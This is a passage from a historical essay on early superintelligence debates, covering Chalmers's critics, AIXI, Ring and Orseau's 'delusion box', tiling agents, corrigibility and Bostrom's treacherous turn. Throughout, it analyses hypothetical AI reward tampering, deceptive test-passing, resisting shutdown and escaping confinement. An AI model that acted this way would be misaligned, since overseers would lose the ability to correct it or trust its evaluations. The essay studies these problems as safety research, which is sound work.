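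This shows that the argument is valid, but a definition doesn't establish that real machines will improve by ten points. McDermott's series may still describe the world, and if it does, the premise that each machine can build a successor that meets the minimum is false. Chalmers accepted that critics could question this premise, and his defence of the argument's logic left the factual question unresolved.

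McDermott also objected that no method of improving AI can keep working forever. Chalmers answered that he needed extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. He added that cleverer machines would keep finding new methods. He thought that even if intelligence had a ceiling not far above ours, speed and numbers could produce something close to AI++. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years.

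Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this being would have to work 158 million times as fast as the whole project did. Much of the project's time went into building factories and running experiments, which faster thinking would not have sped up in proportion. The example shows that speed can substitute for cleverness in pure thought, but exaggerates how far speed can do so in engineering.

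### Too weak, or impossible

Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Scores on intelligence tests had been rising by about three points a decade, and civilisation was becoming more capable even faster, so Hanson argued that ordinary trends would eventually produce superintelligence without Good's loop. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timing. At three points a decade, scores would rise by 90 points in three centuries, which might make people cleverer than anyone now alive, but not as far above us as we are above mice. By Hanson's account, an increase on that scale had taken 100,000 years, and Chalmers said Hanson gave no argument for compressing it into a few hundred.

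Chalmers was a little unfair here. Hanson did have an argument, which extrapolated from earlier jumps in the growth rate, as he had against Yudkowsky in 2008, though it rested on very few jumps. Hanson was also measuring what a whole civilisation can do, while Chalmers was measuring individual minds, so both could be right.

Bringsjord tried to prove that the argument fails. He put ordinary computers in a class called M2, and machines that can solve problems no ordinary computer can in a higher class, M3. A machine in M2 can never create one in M3, so he concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers answered that superintelligence doesn't require M3. If human minds are in M2, then so are the minds of mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that people are near the top of the class. Chalmers also pointed out that if there are natural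 processes no computer can imitate, an M2 machine with access to the physical world might use them to build an M3 machine.

Bringsjord's first argument fails because it redefines intelligence. A proof that a machine can't leave its computational class doesn't show how much more intelligent than people it could become within that class. His second argument was that humans are already in M3 and AI can't get there. This was Penrose's position in different terms, and Chalmers referred readers to his own 1995 reply to Penrose.

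One contribution did lead Chalmers to weaken part of his case. Shulman and Bostrom found a problem with using ourselves as evidence in the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, anyone who wonders about it must live on one where it did. Our existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a blind process can easily produce intelligence. Octopus intelligence, which evolved separately from ours, is better evidence that this is fairly easy. Chalmers still took the evolutionary argument seriously, but he decided to give it a secondary role and rely mainly on brain simulation.

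### The premise that nobody examined closely

Chalmers wrote that it was "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, since the success of his argument might depend largely on it. He overlooked some partial attempts to do so. According to Awret, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that gains in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design, which directly challenges the thesis. McDermott's shrinking series also challenges it. But neither challenge led anyone to investigate how large the returns were likely to be.

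Chalmers had offered little evidence for the thesis. His main example was that Turing differed only slightly from an average person in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs "nothing of importance". This compares one exceptional man with everybody else and leaves out the engineers and earlier mathematics that Turing's work depended on. At best, it shows that small differences in ability near the human level lead to large differences in what people design. The argument for AI++ depends on the thesis holding for dozens of generations beyond that level.

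A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody that tests the argument for an intelligence explosion well. If a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher, and teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, then a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the human brain limits what pupils can learn. He thought designing machines might be different in both respects. He was probably right about the brain, since a designer can add hardware to a machine. But the parody shows that to predict an explosion, someone has to find out how much each generation can improve the next, as well as whether it can.

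The answer also depends on how one measures intelligence. Suppose successive machines score 100, 110, 120 and 130. The gains are equal, but on a logarithmic scale each is smaller than the last, so gains that stay above a fixed minimum on one scale may not do so on the other. Chalmers therefore limited his argument to scales that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence. For people who doubted that intelligence is one thing, he restated the argument for any ability, such as programming, that helps a machine create others with more of it.

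Block, who had been expected to write for the symposium, raised that doubt in person. *The Singularity, Again*, a report of a discussion with Block and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, records his suggestion that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks", which, by the report's account, wouldn't explode. Chalmers's restatement answers part of this. If programming is one of the tricks, it might still improve itself, but whether the other tricks would improve along with it is an empirical question.

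Yudkowsky, in his 2013 report, and Thorstad, in his paper, later addressed the question that the commentators had neglected. The philosopher Toby Ord expressed the returns as an exponent in a growth equation, similar to the exponent that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. In those terms, a fixed percentage gain per generation produces steady exponential growth if every generation takes the same time, and an explosion only if the generations also get shorter.

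### Guards, contracts and locked rooms

In the target article, Chalmers discussed what superintelligent machines would want by comparing two philosophical traditions. David Hume held that reason doesn't determine values, which implies that a machine could have any level of intelligence and want anything. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right, and intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion might lead to a "morality explosion" too. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. He warned that if a machine valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence, people couldn't expect to survive in the long run.

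He also described, in about a page, how engineers might give a machine values. They could write down its goals if they programmed it directly, but if it learned or evolved, they could influence the result only by rewarding or selecting for certain actions. A machine that had evolved to reproduce itself would not be especially likely to defer to humans. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued about the difficulties of the learning method in 2006. None of the 26 contributions focused on that method, although the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that human values vary too much for simple constraints on a machine's values to work.

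The three contributions about handling a singularity dealt mainly with ways to control machines from outside. Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers, to prevent anyone from building a more advanced AI until people understood the risks. Chalmers objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so somebody would probably have an ordinary AI one level more intelligent by the time the nanny was ready. Only an enormous, coordinated project might avoid this, and a single breakaway group could ruin it.

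Hanson compared people to an older generation and superintelligent machines to a younger one. The old have always worried that the young will neglect them and abandon their values, and he recommended the usual solution of paying the young through legally enforced contracts. Chalmers doubted that people would have anything the machines wanted, or that much more powerful machines would respect human law, and cited what had happened when invading societies met indigenous ones.

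The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy wrote about confinement. Chalmers had suggested developing AI inside a simulated world and watching it from outside, but he thought a perfectly sealed world would be impossible or pointless. People have to observe a machine to learn anything from it, and Chalmers, like Vinge, expected a superintelligence to find a way to get itself released. Yampolskiy connected confinement to the problem of how to stop a program leaking information, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson had described in 1973. He concluded that people should never let the AI out, even if they thought it benign. Chalmers expected somebody to build an unconfined AI sooner or later, and wanted the first one to be friendly.

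Chalmers's answers to Hanson and Yampolskiy both depended on the machines' values. Contracts work only if the machines care about what people can offer, and confinement only postpones the day when someone has to trust a machine. Chalmers told Hanson that it would be "crucial" to get the values within an appropriate range. The people who designed learning systems could have been especially useful in working out how to do that, but a philosophical article with numbered premises gave them more obvious things to criticize.

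### Critics beside the chapters

*Singularity Hypotheses*, a 441-page book that Springer published in April 2013, divided the subject differently. Its four editors, Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, invited computer scientists, physicists, philosophers, economists and others to write. They promised on the book's website that its peer-reviewed essays would recast the singularity as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture".

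Chalmers's conclusion allows centuries for its prediction to come true and makes an exception for anything that stops people or machines from going ahead, so nobody now alive could refute it by waiting. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's chapter was more specific about dates. MIRI's *“Singularity Hypotheses” Published* (2013) summarised it as arguing that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow, and a danger that an uncontrolled explosion would destroy everything people value. But because the forecast was only of a "substantial chance", the absence of human-level AI by 2100 would not refute it either.

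The table of contents of *The Singularity Hypothesis* lists 21 responses, covering 17 of the 20 chapters, but no replies to those responses. In the symposium, Chalmers had been given the final reply. After the introduction, four of the book's chapters considered artificial superintelligence, five the concerns it raised, four the enhancement of humans, and six the case for scepticism. Dangers and goals thus received a larger share of the book (five of 19 chapters) than of the symposium (three of 26 contributions), partly because MIRI's researchers and associates wrote four of the book's chapters, including three of those five.

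The book also printed responses by machine ethics researchers alongside chapters by superintelligence writers. Allen and Wallach responded to a chapter by Omohundro, and Allen responded to one by Yudkowsky. Only three years earlier, Allen had left the ultimate abilities of artificial moral agents to science fiction and futurism. Yudkowsky's chapter was a shortened version of his 2008 paper, so the exchange was less current than it could have been.

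In a response of a couple of pages, Hanson argued that Muehlhauser and Salamon's worry had little to do with AI. Change was accelerating, so each generation would live to see more powerful descendants with different values, whether biological or mechanical. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted people to delay more capable machines until they could give them stable, desirable goals. Hanson called this "value totalitarianism", because it would require some central power to control every team's work and sacrifice growth until the problem of giving machines such goals was solved. He still thought the idea deserved consideration.

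*2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reproduced the response online, and its introducer objected that one could also call a computer virus a descendant, but nobody would conclude that people should treat it like a child. Hanson needed to show that AI would resemble children in the ways that matter. This objection is sound, but it doesn't address his political point that if safety requires every laboratory to wait, somebody has to make them wait. The people who wanted the delay had said much less about enforcing it than about utility functions.

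The editors placed Horvitz and Selman's interim report among the sceptical chapters. In his response, Arel discussed brain-inspired work he found promising. One example he gave was "deep machine learning", which uses many layers of processing loosely inspired by the cortex. Within a few years deep learning had become the main method in AI. Arel also asked how long people would have before they could no longer control human-level machines.

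Readers disagreed about how well the mixture worked. Hutter, who had contributed to the Chalmers symposium, welcomed the book as a sign that the singularity had at last become an acceptable research subject. *Book review* (2013), on an investor's blog, found the quality very uneven. Some chapters reminded the reviewer of cautious versions of LessWrong, the website where Yudkowsky and his readers discussed AI and rationality, while others reflected a completely different worldview. The chapter that most interested the reviewer was by Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, who saw no likely obstacle to a rapid intelligence explosion. The reviewer thought they had underestimated how much slow experiments would delay it.

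The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey praised the sceptical chapters and the printed responses in an endorsement on the publisher's page for *Singularity Hypotheses*. He regretted that the book omitted the question of whether mathematicians might prove the necessary kind of self-improvement impossible, as Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

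## How did the wish for rigour shape the first technical research?

De Grey wanted mathematicians to study self-improvement, and a few people who worried about superintelligence had already begun to do so. They had no superintelligent machine to test, and verbal disputes, like the one over smiling faces, tended to end with each side accusing the other of missing the point. But they could define an ideal machine exactly and work out what it would do.

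In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues thought it might be possible to guarantee what a machine was trying to do, though not what it would achieve. For example, inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue might show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones, but nobody could tell from this that it would beat Garry Kasparov. The researchers wanted very strong guarantees because a self-improving machine might change its own code a million times. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the machine's goals, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 percent.

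### An agent that nobody can build

Much of the early mathematics started from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis about the world. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI drops the programs that don't match its observations, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. No computer can do this calculation, because it covers every possible program, including those that run for ever. Researchers did build a crude approximation that learned to play Pac-Man.

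AIXI appealed to practitioners because it described general intelligence in a few equations without assuming any particular method. In 2007 Legg and Hutter used the same framework to define a universal measure of intelligence, based on how much reward an agent can earn across many environments. Hibbard thought Hutter's theory had significantly advanced the mathematics of rational agents.

The equations also let critics make specific objections. Yudkowsky concluded from them that AIXI would try to seize control of its reward. He also pointed out that AIXI's hypotheses place the agent outside the world it acts on. AIXI therefore can't represent destroying its own computer, and might drop an anvil on its own head. In his experience, would-be AI designers usually answered such objections by saying they had meant something else. Hutter's equations were too precise for him to do that, and by Yudkowsky's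 account, Hutter came to agree that AIXI would kill its users and take over its reward button.

### The delusion box

Three papers at the 2011 AGI conference used this kind of mathematics to study what agents would do if they could interfere with themselves or their rewards. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gave AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. The box stands for any similar real-world shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards.

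Suppose a cleaning robot gets a daily reward between 0 and 1, depending on how clean the floor looks to a camera. Cleaning the floor earns 0.8 on average. The robot could instead tape a photograph of a spotless floor over the lens, and it estimates a 90 percent chance that this would fool the camera and earn the full 1.

- Taping up the photograph is worth at least 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- Cleaning is worth at most (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.82, even if honest work would earn full marks whenever the camera can't be fooled.

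The robot therefore tapes up the photograph and leaves the floor dirty. It may know that the floor is dirty, but its reward doesn't depend on the floor. Ring and Orseau showed that, in general, such an agent will cheat once its confidence that the trick works exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − r), where r is the average honest reward. For this robot, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83 percent.

Ring and Orseau argued that an agent with a fixed goal would also cheat if its goal depended only on what it observed. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would cheat too, because it could feed itself a predictable signal. Only an agent that sought knowledge would have no reason to use a box that let it write its own signals, because it would learn nothing from them.

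Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. An agent that can give itself the maximum reward forever has little to protect except the code that lets it do so. They argued that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one designed only to survive. This made Omohundro's claim about self-preservation more precise, though under narrow assumptions. They called most of their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for AGI. Such an agent wouldn't deceive itself, but nothing in its design would stop it from harming people to learn more about them.

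Daniel Dewey's paper at the same conference proposed that a machine should be uncertain about what to value and learn it from evidence. The machine considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(U, given the evidence) × U(outcome).

Suppose the cleaning robot finds papers spread over a desk. It estimates a 70 percent chance that the owner wants them tidied, in which case tidying would gain 10 points, and a 30 percent chance that she has arranged them carefully, in which case tidying would lose 50. Tidying is worth 7 − 15 = −8 points on average, so the robot leaves the papers alone. Uncertainty about its goal has made it cautious. But someone still has to specify how the robot should use evidence to infer what people want. If the robot treats her approval as decisive, it may do better by changing what she approves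 of. Hibbard found a similar error in his own proposal a year later.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm cited both 2011 papers when they set aside "today's reinforcement learning agents". They thought such an agent might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. They instead discussed a future machine whose utility function referred to states of the world. This choice avoided the problem with the camera but left out one of the main kinds of learning system that practitioners were building.

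### Karnofsky's objections

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long criticism of the institute. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors and was a possible source of money for the institute. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the institute. Karnofsky declined to recommend it and made three main objections.

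He first imagined that the institute had built a superintelligent machine and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. He wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would depend on a complex theory nobody had tested. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still publish faulty security proofs after decades of practice, sometimes because they have defined "security" wrongly.

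Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. In his description, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but a tool then explains the result to the user, whereas an agent carries out the action. He thought almost all software could work as a tool, and that an advanced tool could help people solve the problem of Friendly AI before anyone built an agent.

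Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would hardly slow down to apply a theory of friendliness, so security measures would be more useful than the theory.

His third objection was that AI would probably develop in ways that made the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals irrelevant. He had said in 2011 that some of the institute's work seemed "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

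Karnofsky also doubted the organisation's competence. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, and he thought an institute with such important claims should have more impressive endorsements. It did have some, including one from Google's lead AGI developer, Moshe Looks, whom Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted as telling AI developers that they "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says" (GiveWell, 2011). But Karnofsky wanted well-known supporters to endorse the institute's specific arguments, which he suspected Thiel and Kurzweil disagreed with.

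Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, said the complaints were generally either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or mistaken in ways it hadn't clearly explained in writing.

Yudkowsky replied to the proposal about tools by arguing that explaining the machine's advice was the hard part. If Deep Blue advises moving a pawn and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the resulting protein will work. They would have to trust the machine, and making it trustworthy would require much the same expertise as making a safe agent. He also denied that software naturally works by giving advice. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs buy and sell faster than anyone could approve each trade.

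Karnofsky was right that the institute, like Omohundro, had mostly assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. But Yudkowsky had the better argument about where the market would lead, because asking for approval takes time and people pay for work they don't have to supervise. The language models that became popular in the 2020s began mainly as tools that answered questions, and companies then gave them the means to act.

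### A problem chosen for being crisp

At the start of 2013, Muehlhauser moved the institute, soon known as MIRI, from strategy research towards mathematics. That October, he and Yudkowsky defended the change to Karnofsky and two younger researchers with technical backgrounds, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In Open Philanthropy's record of the discussion, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser said that nobody else was likely to make the technical progress, that technical problems attracted the cleverest people, and that academics were far more interested in technical work than in strategy. The institute worked mainly by holding workshops. One in November 2012 had led to work on probability and logic by Paul Christiano, who had since presented it at Harvard.

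The workshops' best-known problem was how an agent could trust a successor that reasons the same way. *Tiling agents* describes an agent as "tiling" when it creates similar or slightly better agents, which do the same in turn. Suppose an agent called Parent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. Parent is considering whether to build Child, a faster agent that follows the same rule with the same axioms.

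1. Parent can prove that Child will act only if Child has proved from T that the action is safe.
2. To approve of Child, Parent has to conclude that those actions really are safe.
3. Parent therefore needs a principle: if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that T can prove anyway.
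5. So Parent can't approve of Child's proofs in general. It would have to prove in advance that each action was safe, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor.

Adding the principle to T doesn't help. If T could prove the principle for the statement "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that 0 = 1, and all its proofs would be worthless. Parent can safely trust a Child with weaker axioms, but then each generation is weaker than the last. Chalmers found a similar difficulty in Penrose's argument, where a reasoner completely certain of its own consistency ran into a contradiction.

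Yudkowsky didn't think this was a major obstacle to AI. He told Steinhardt that the eventual theory might avoid it, and that he valued the problem because it was "crisp and mathy" enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt admitted that he had heard this several times and had always taken it to mean that the obstacle was real but small. Outsiders could easily make the same mistake, since researchers normally publish on the problems they consider most important. Steinhardt was much more interested in how a machine could acquire a utility function it didn't start with, as in Dewey's proposal.

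They also disagreed about whether proof was the right standard. Yudkowsky trusted statistics when new cases came from the same source as the tested ones, but not when a machine became superintelligent, because so much about its situation would change at once. Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, and that an AI too fragile to cope would never become very capable. Yudkowsky answered that this works for beliefs but not for values. A machine that believes things fall upwards will soon make predictions that fail, but if a tenth of its utility function is wrong, no failed prediction will reveal the error. That is a strong argument against relying on capability to make a machine safe, though it doesn't show that anyone can produce the proofs.

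### Theory before machines

On 23 December 2014, MIRI announced a fuller programme in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a system "aligned" if it was smarter than humans and reliably pursued beneficial goals. They set three challenges: to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, to specify good goals, and to make sure it helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

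Soares and Fallenstein began their case with a 2002 experiment in which researchers used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. They argued that a superintelligent machine might find far stranger solutions, so tests alone couldn't justify confidence in it.

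Soares and Fallenstein compared the theory they wanted with the theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly by searching a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but Shannon's description shows what practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of general intelligence. They accepted that practice often comes before theory, but thought theory had to come first where mistakes could cost lives.

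AIXI was their example of a partial success. It places the agent outside its world. It also defines success by what the agent observes, so an agent might score highly simply by taking control of its observations. One remedy is to define the goal in terms of the world, for example as the amount of diamond in it. Programmers could define diamond by its atomic structure, but the machine might model the world using quantum physics, with nothing that corresponds neatly to the programmers' atoms. The machine would then need some way to identify diamond in that model.

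Another topic was decision theory. Suppose an agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If the agent treats the copy's choice as fixed, defecting always scores more. But the copy will do whatever the agent does, so the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each, and cooperating is better. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would give the right answer even when the other player was only a close imitation.

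MIRI's researchers chose topics that they could work on at once and that ordinary AI research would probably neglect. This was a sensible use of a small budget, but it steered them away from the methods that most practitioners used. One reader who commented on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that a useful theory of safety could be developed before advanced machines. The reader thought safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

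### The shutdown button

At the 2013 meeting Yudkowsky had proposed another problem: designing an agent that pursues a goal but doesn't block people from switching it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly checks an input and stops if it reads "one". Yudkowsky objected that this was a feature of the computer and not of the agent's reasoning, because an agent trying to keep working would build itself a new computer without it.

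A 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong called the missing quality "corrigibility", meaning an agent's willingness to let people correct it. Burden et al. summarise the problem the paper raises as a choice among three unsatisfactory scores for being shut down. Suppose a machine's expected score is 10 points if it keeps working normally.

- If shutdown scores 0, the machine loses 10 points whenever someone presses the button, so it has reason to resist.
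- If shutdown scores 20, it has reason to frighten people into pressing the button.
- If shutdown scores 10, the machine seems indifferent, but now it has a reason to gamble. Take a risky plan with an even chance of 20 points or nothing. If the plan fails, the machine can force a shutdown and collect 10. The gamble is worth (½ × 20) + (½ × 10) = 15, which is better than working normally.

The 2015 paper left the problem open, but it did turn a vague worry about off switches into something a programmer could check on paper. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) presented the problem of "suspend buttons" to an audience at Google.

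### Respect and neglect

Mathematics helped the research gain academic respect. Ring and Orseau's two 2011 papers won a prize for AGI theory, and Yudkowsky lectured at MIT in 2013. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cited MIRI's agenda and the broader 2015 research priorities document among the earlier work it built on. It also discussed agents that exploit bugs in their simulated environments, which is the robot's camera trick in a system that people had built. But it proposed learning what users want from their feedback, which is closer to Dewey's paper than to the Löb problem.

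The 2013 conversation is the clearest evidence that formality drew attention away from learning systems. Steinhardt described programs that infer an expert driver's goals from how they drive. Yudkowsky hadn't heard of the method, although it was some of the existing work closest to the problem of learning human goals. He reasonably doubted it, because programmers had to supply categories such as "slippery road" in advance. He also said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky answered that researchers now understood the newer networks better than the old ones.

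MIRI had considered machine learning. Muehlhauser said that the easiest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. He and Yudkowsky expected such a system to be very hard to make safe, so they studied how to build a different kind from the start. Their plan would work only if somebody finished the safer design before the easier one succeeded, and Muehlhauser called doubts that a small nonprofit could manage this "quite reasonable". Karnofsky advised them to spend more time with people who worked on AI and less with whichever academics would listen. This was good advice, although in 2013 practitioners also had no system like today's language models for MIRI to study.

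MIRI broadened its programme. Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems, including ways to avoid large side effects when a system's objective is slightly wrong. MIRI later lost confidence that technical research would succeed in time. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

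A few researchers kept working on the older problems. Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but he hadn't shown when such agents could trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic results on that question for agents that maximise expected utility.

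## What changed in 2014 and 2015?

MIRI published its research agenda during a much larger public argument about superintelligence, which Bostrom had started that summer with his book *Superintelligence*. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that the book began as one chapter of a work on catastrophic risks and grew until it replaced the rest. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. Well-known AI researchers, many of whom had rarely discussed the subject unless asked, began to contradict one another in public.

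### What the book added

*Superintelligence* joined mostly older ideas into one long argument. Good had already described the intelligence explosion, and Bostrom's 2012 article contained the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Brundage (2015), who reviewed the book for *Futures*, found that it roughly followed its subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". Bostrom also sorted proposals for control into those that limit what a machine can do and those that shape its goals, and he described how each might fail.

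Bostrom paid particular attention to why tests might mislead. He argued that a machine with bad goals that understands its situation will behave well while people can still switch it off, because good behaviour is its best way of getting released. He called the moment when it stops pretending the "treacherous turn". Suppose one machine in five is unsafe, and safe machines pass a test 99 percent of the time. If unsafe machines pass only 30 percent of the time, a pass cuts the probability that a machine is unsafe from 20 percent to about 7 percent. If they recognise the test and pass as often as safe machines do, the probability stays at 20 percent. Hanson had expected developers to test their machines as they approached human level, but such tests would be least informative about unsafe machines capable of recognising them.

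Bostrom claimed less than many academic readers assumed. He wrote that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be near, and he thought the experts in his own survey had given too little probability to late dates. He was "noncommittal" about whether a superintelligence would be conscious. In a footnote, he said that a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something, but that this seemed irrelevant to the book. Several critics nevertheless attacked him as if he had predicted that conscious, hostile machines would arrive soon.

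### Searle's review

Searle reviewed the book in the 9 October 2014 issue of the *New York Review of Books*, together with *The 4th Revolution* by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains the distinction he relied on. Mountains and molecules exist whatever anybody thinks, while money and marriage exist only because people treat certain things as money and marriage. Searle put a machine's computation in the second group. People describe Deep Blue as playing chess, but the computer doesn't know that it is playing, or that a knight threatens its queen. On this view, a computer's motives also exist only in people's descriptions of it. He concluded that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

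Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* made a more persuasive case than most of its critics allowed. The argument is that nervous systems both process information and produce consciousness, including desire. Engineers have become very good at building machines that process information, but have made no progress on building conscious ones. A mouse can feel fear and desire and a laptop can't, so more processing is probably not what produces them. There is therefore no more reason to expect a powerful computer to want to rule people than to expect a table to. Searle allowed that engineers might one day duplicate whatever in the brain causes consciousness, as an artificial heart duplicates pumping. He also accepted that people could program robots to kill.

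The replies argued that a machine's behaviour can be harmful even if the machine isn't conscious. Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) said Searle was wrong, since a self-driving car can obviously hurt someone without being conscious. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) gave the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The software had no malice and did what its code specified, which was not what its programmers intended.

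Searle had already conceded most of this. He wrote that appropriate behaviour is enough for a computer to fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess. It would also be enough for a computer to crash an aeroplane. His argument counts against the idea that machines could hate people, but Bostrom had not predicted that they would. It would count against Bostrom only if superhuman planning required consciousness. MIRI admitted that nobody could rule this out, but Searle didn't argue for it, and Deep Blue was evidence that chess, at least, did not require consciousness. In an angry letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems can't think, but he considered the growing abilities of such systems, "no cleverer than a toaster", a pressing problem.

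### Two robot vacuum cleaners

In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier argued that a swarm of cheap killer drones would be equally dangerous whether teenagers or an algorithm directed it, so people should worry about the drones. The psychologist Steven Pinker added that fears of AI projected "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) agreed with Pinker that being clever is different from wanting something, which is the orthogonality thesis. But under the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine with no wish to dominate anyone might still take resources that people need.

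Brooks and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, joined this discussion. In his Robohub essay, Brooks wrote that deep learning had taught machines to recognise cats, but that such a machine doesn't know a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and has no goals. To be malevolent, he argued, an AI would need to understand the world directly, handle objects better than people do, and understand people well enough to outwit them. He expected each of these to be harder than landing a small winged aircraft on a branch. Engineers had managed that only recently, more than a century after the first aeroplanes, and had needed new mathematics as well as faster computers. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, warned that words such as "think" and "intelligence" each cover many abilities, so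 someone who sees a machine do one impressive thing can easily credit it with all the others.

This was a good reason not to extrapolate from AI's success at recognizing pictures of cats. But Sotala, whose study of past predictions Brooks had cited, replied that if everyone was guessing, people shouldn't be too confident "in either direction".

Russell argued that a machine could do harm without malevolence if it had "the ability to make high-quality decisions" and people had specified its objective badly. If the objective depends on only some of the things a machine can affect, the machine will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a farm can draw up to 100 units of water a day from a river, and its yield is 10 × √w, where w is the water it uses. A machine told to maximise the yield uses all 100 units and leaves the river dry. The last 19 units raise the yield only from 90 to 100, and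 the farmer would gladly have given up that gain to save the river, but nobody included the river in the objective. If the pump can move only 30 units, the same objective leaves 70 in the river, and nobody notices the mistake. Russell compared the problem to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they ask for.

Brooks and Russell both used a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. In Brooks's example, the Roomba doesn't know that houses exist. In Russell's textbook, a robot tasked with cleaning up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. A real Roomba of 2014 couldn't have done this because, as Brooks mentioned, a person had to empty its bin. Brooks was right that the machines of the day were too limited to be dangerous in this way. But giving the robot the ability to empty its own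 bin would have made it more useful and also exposed the flaw in its objective.

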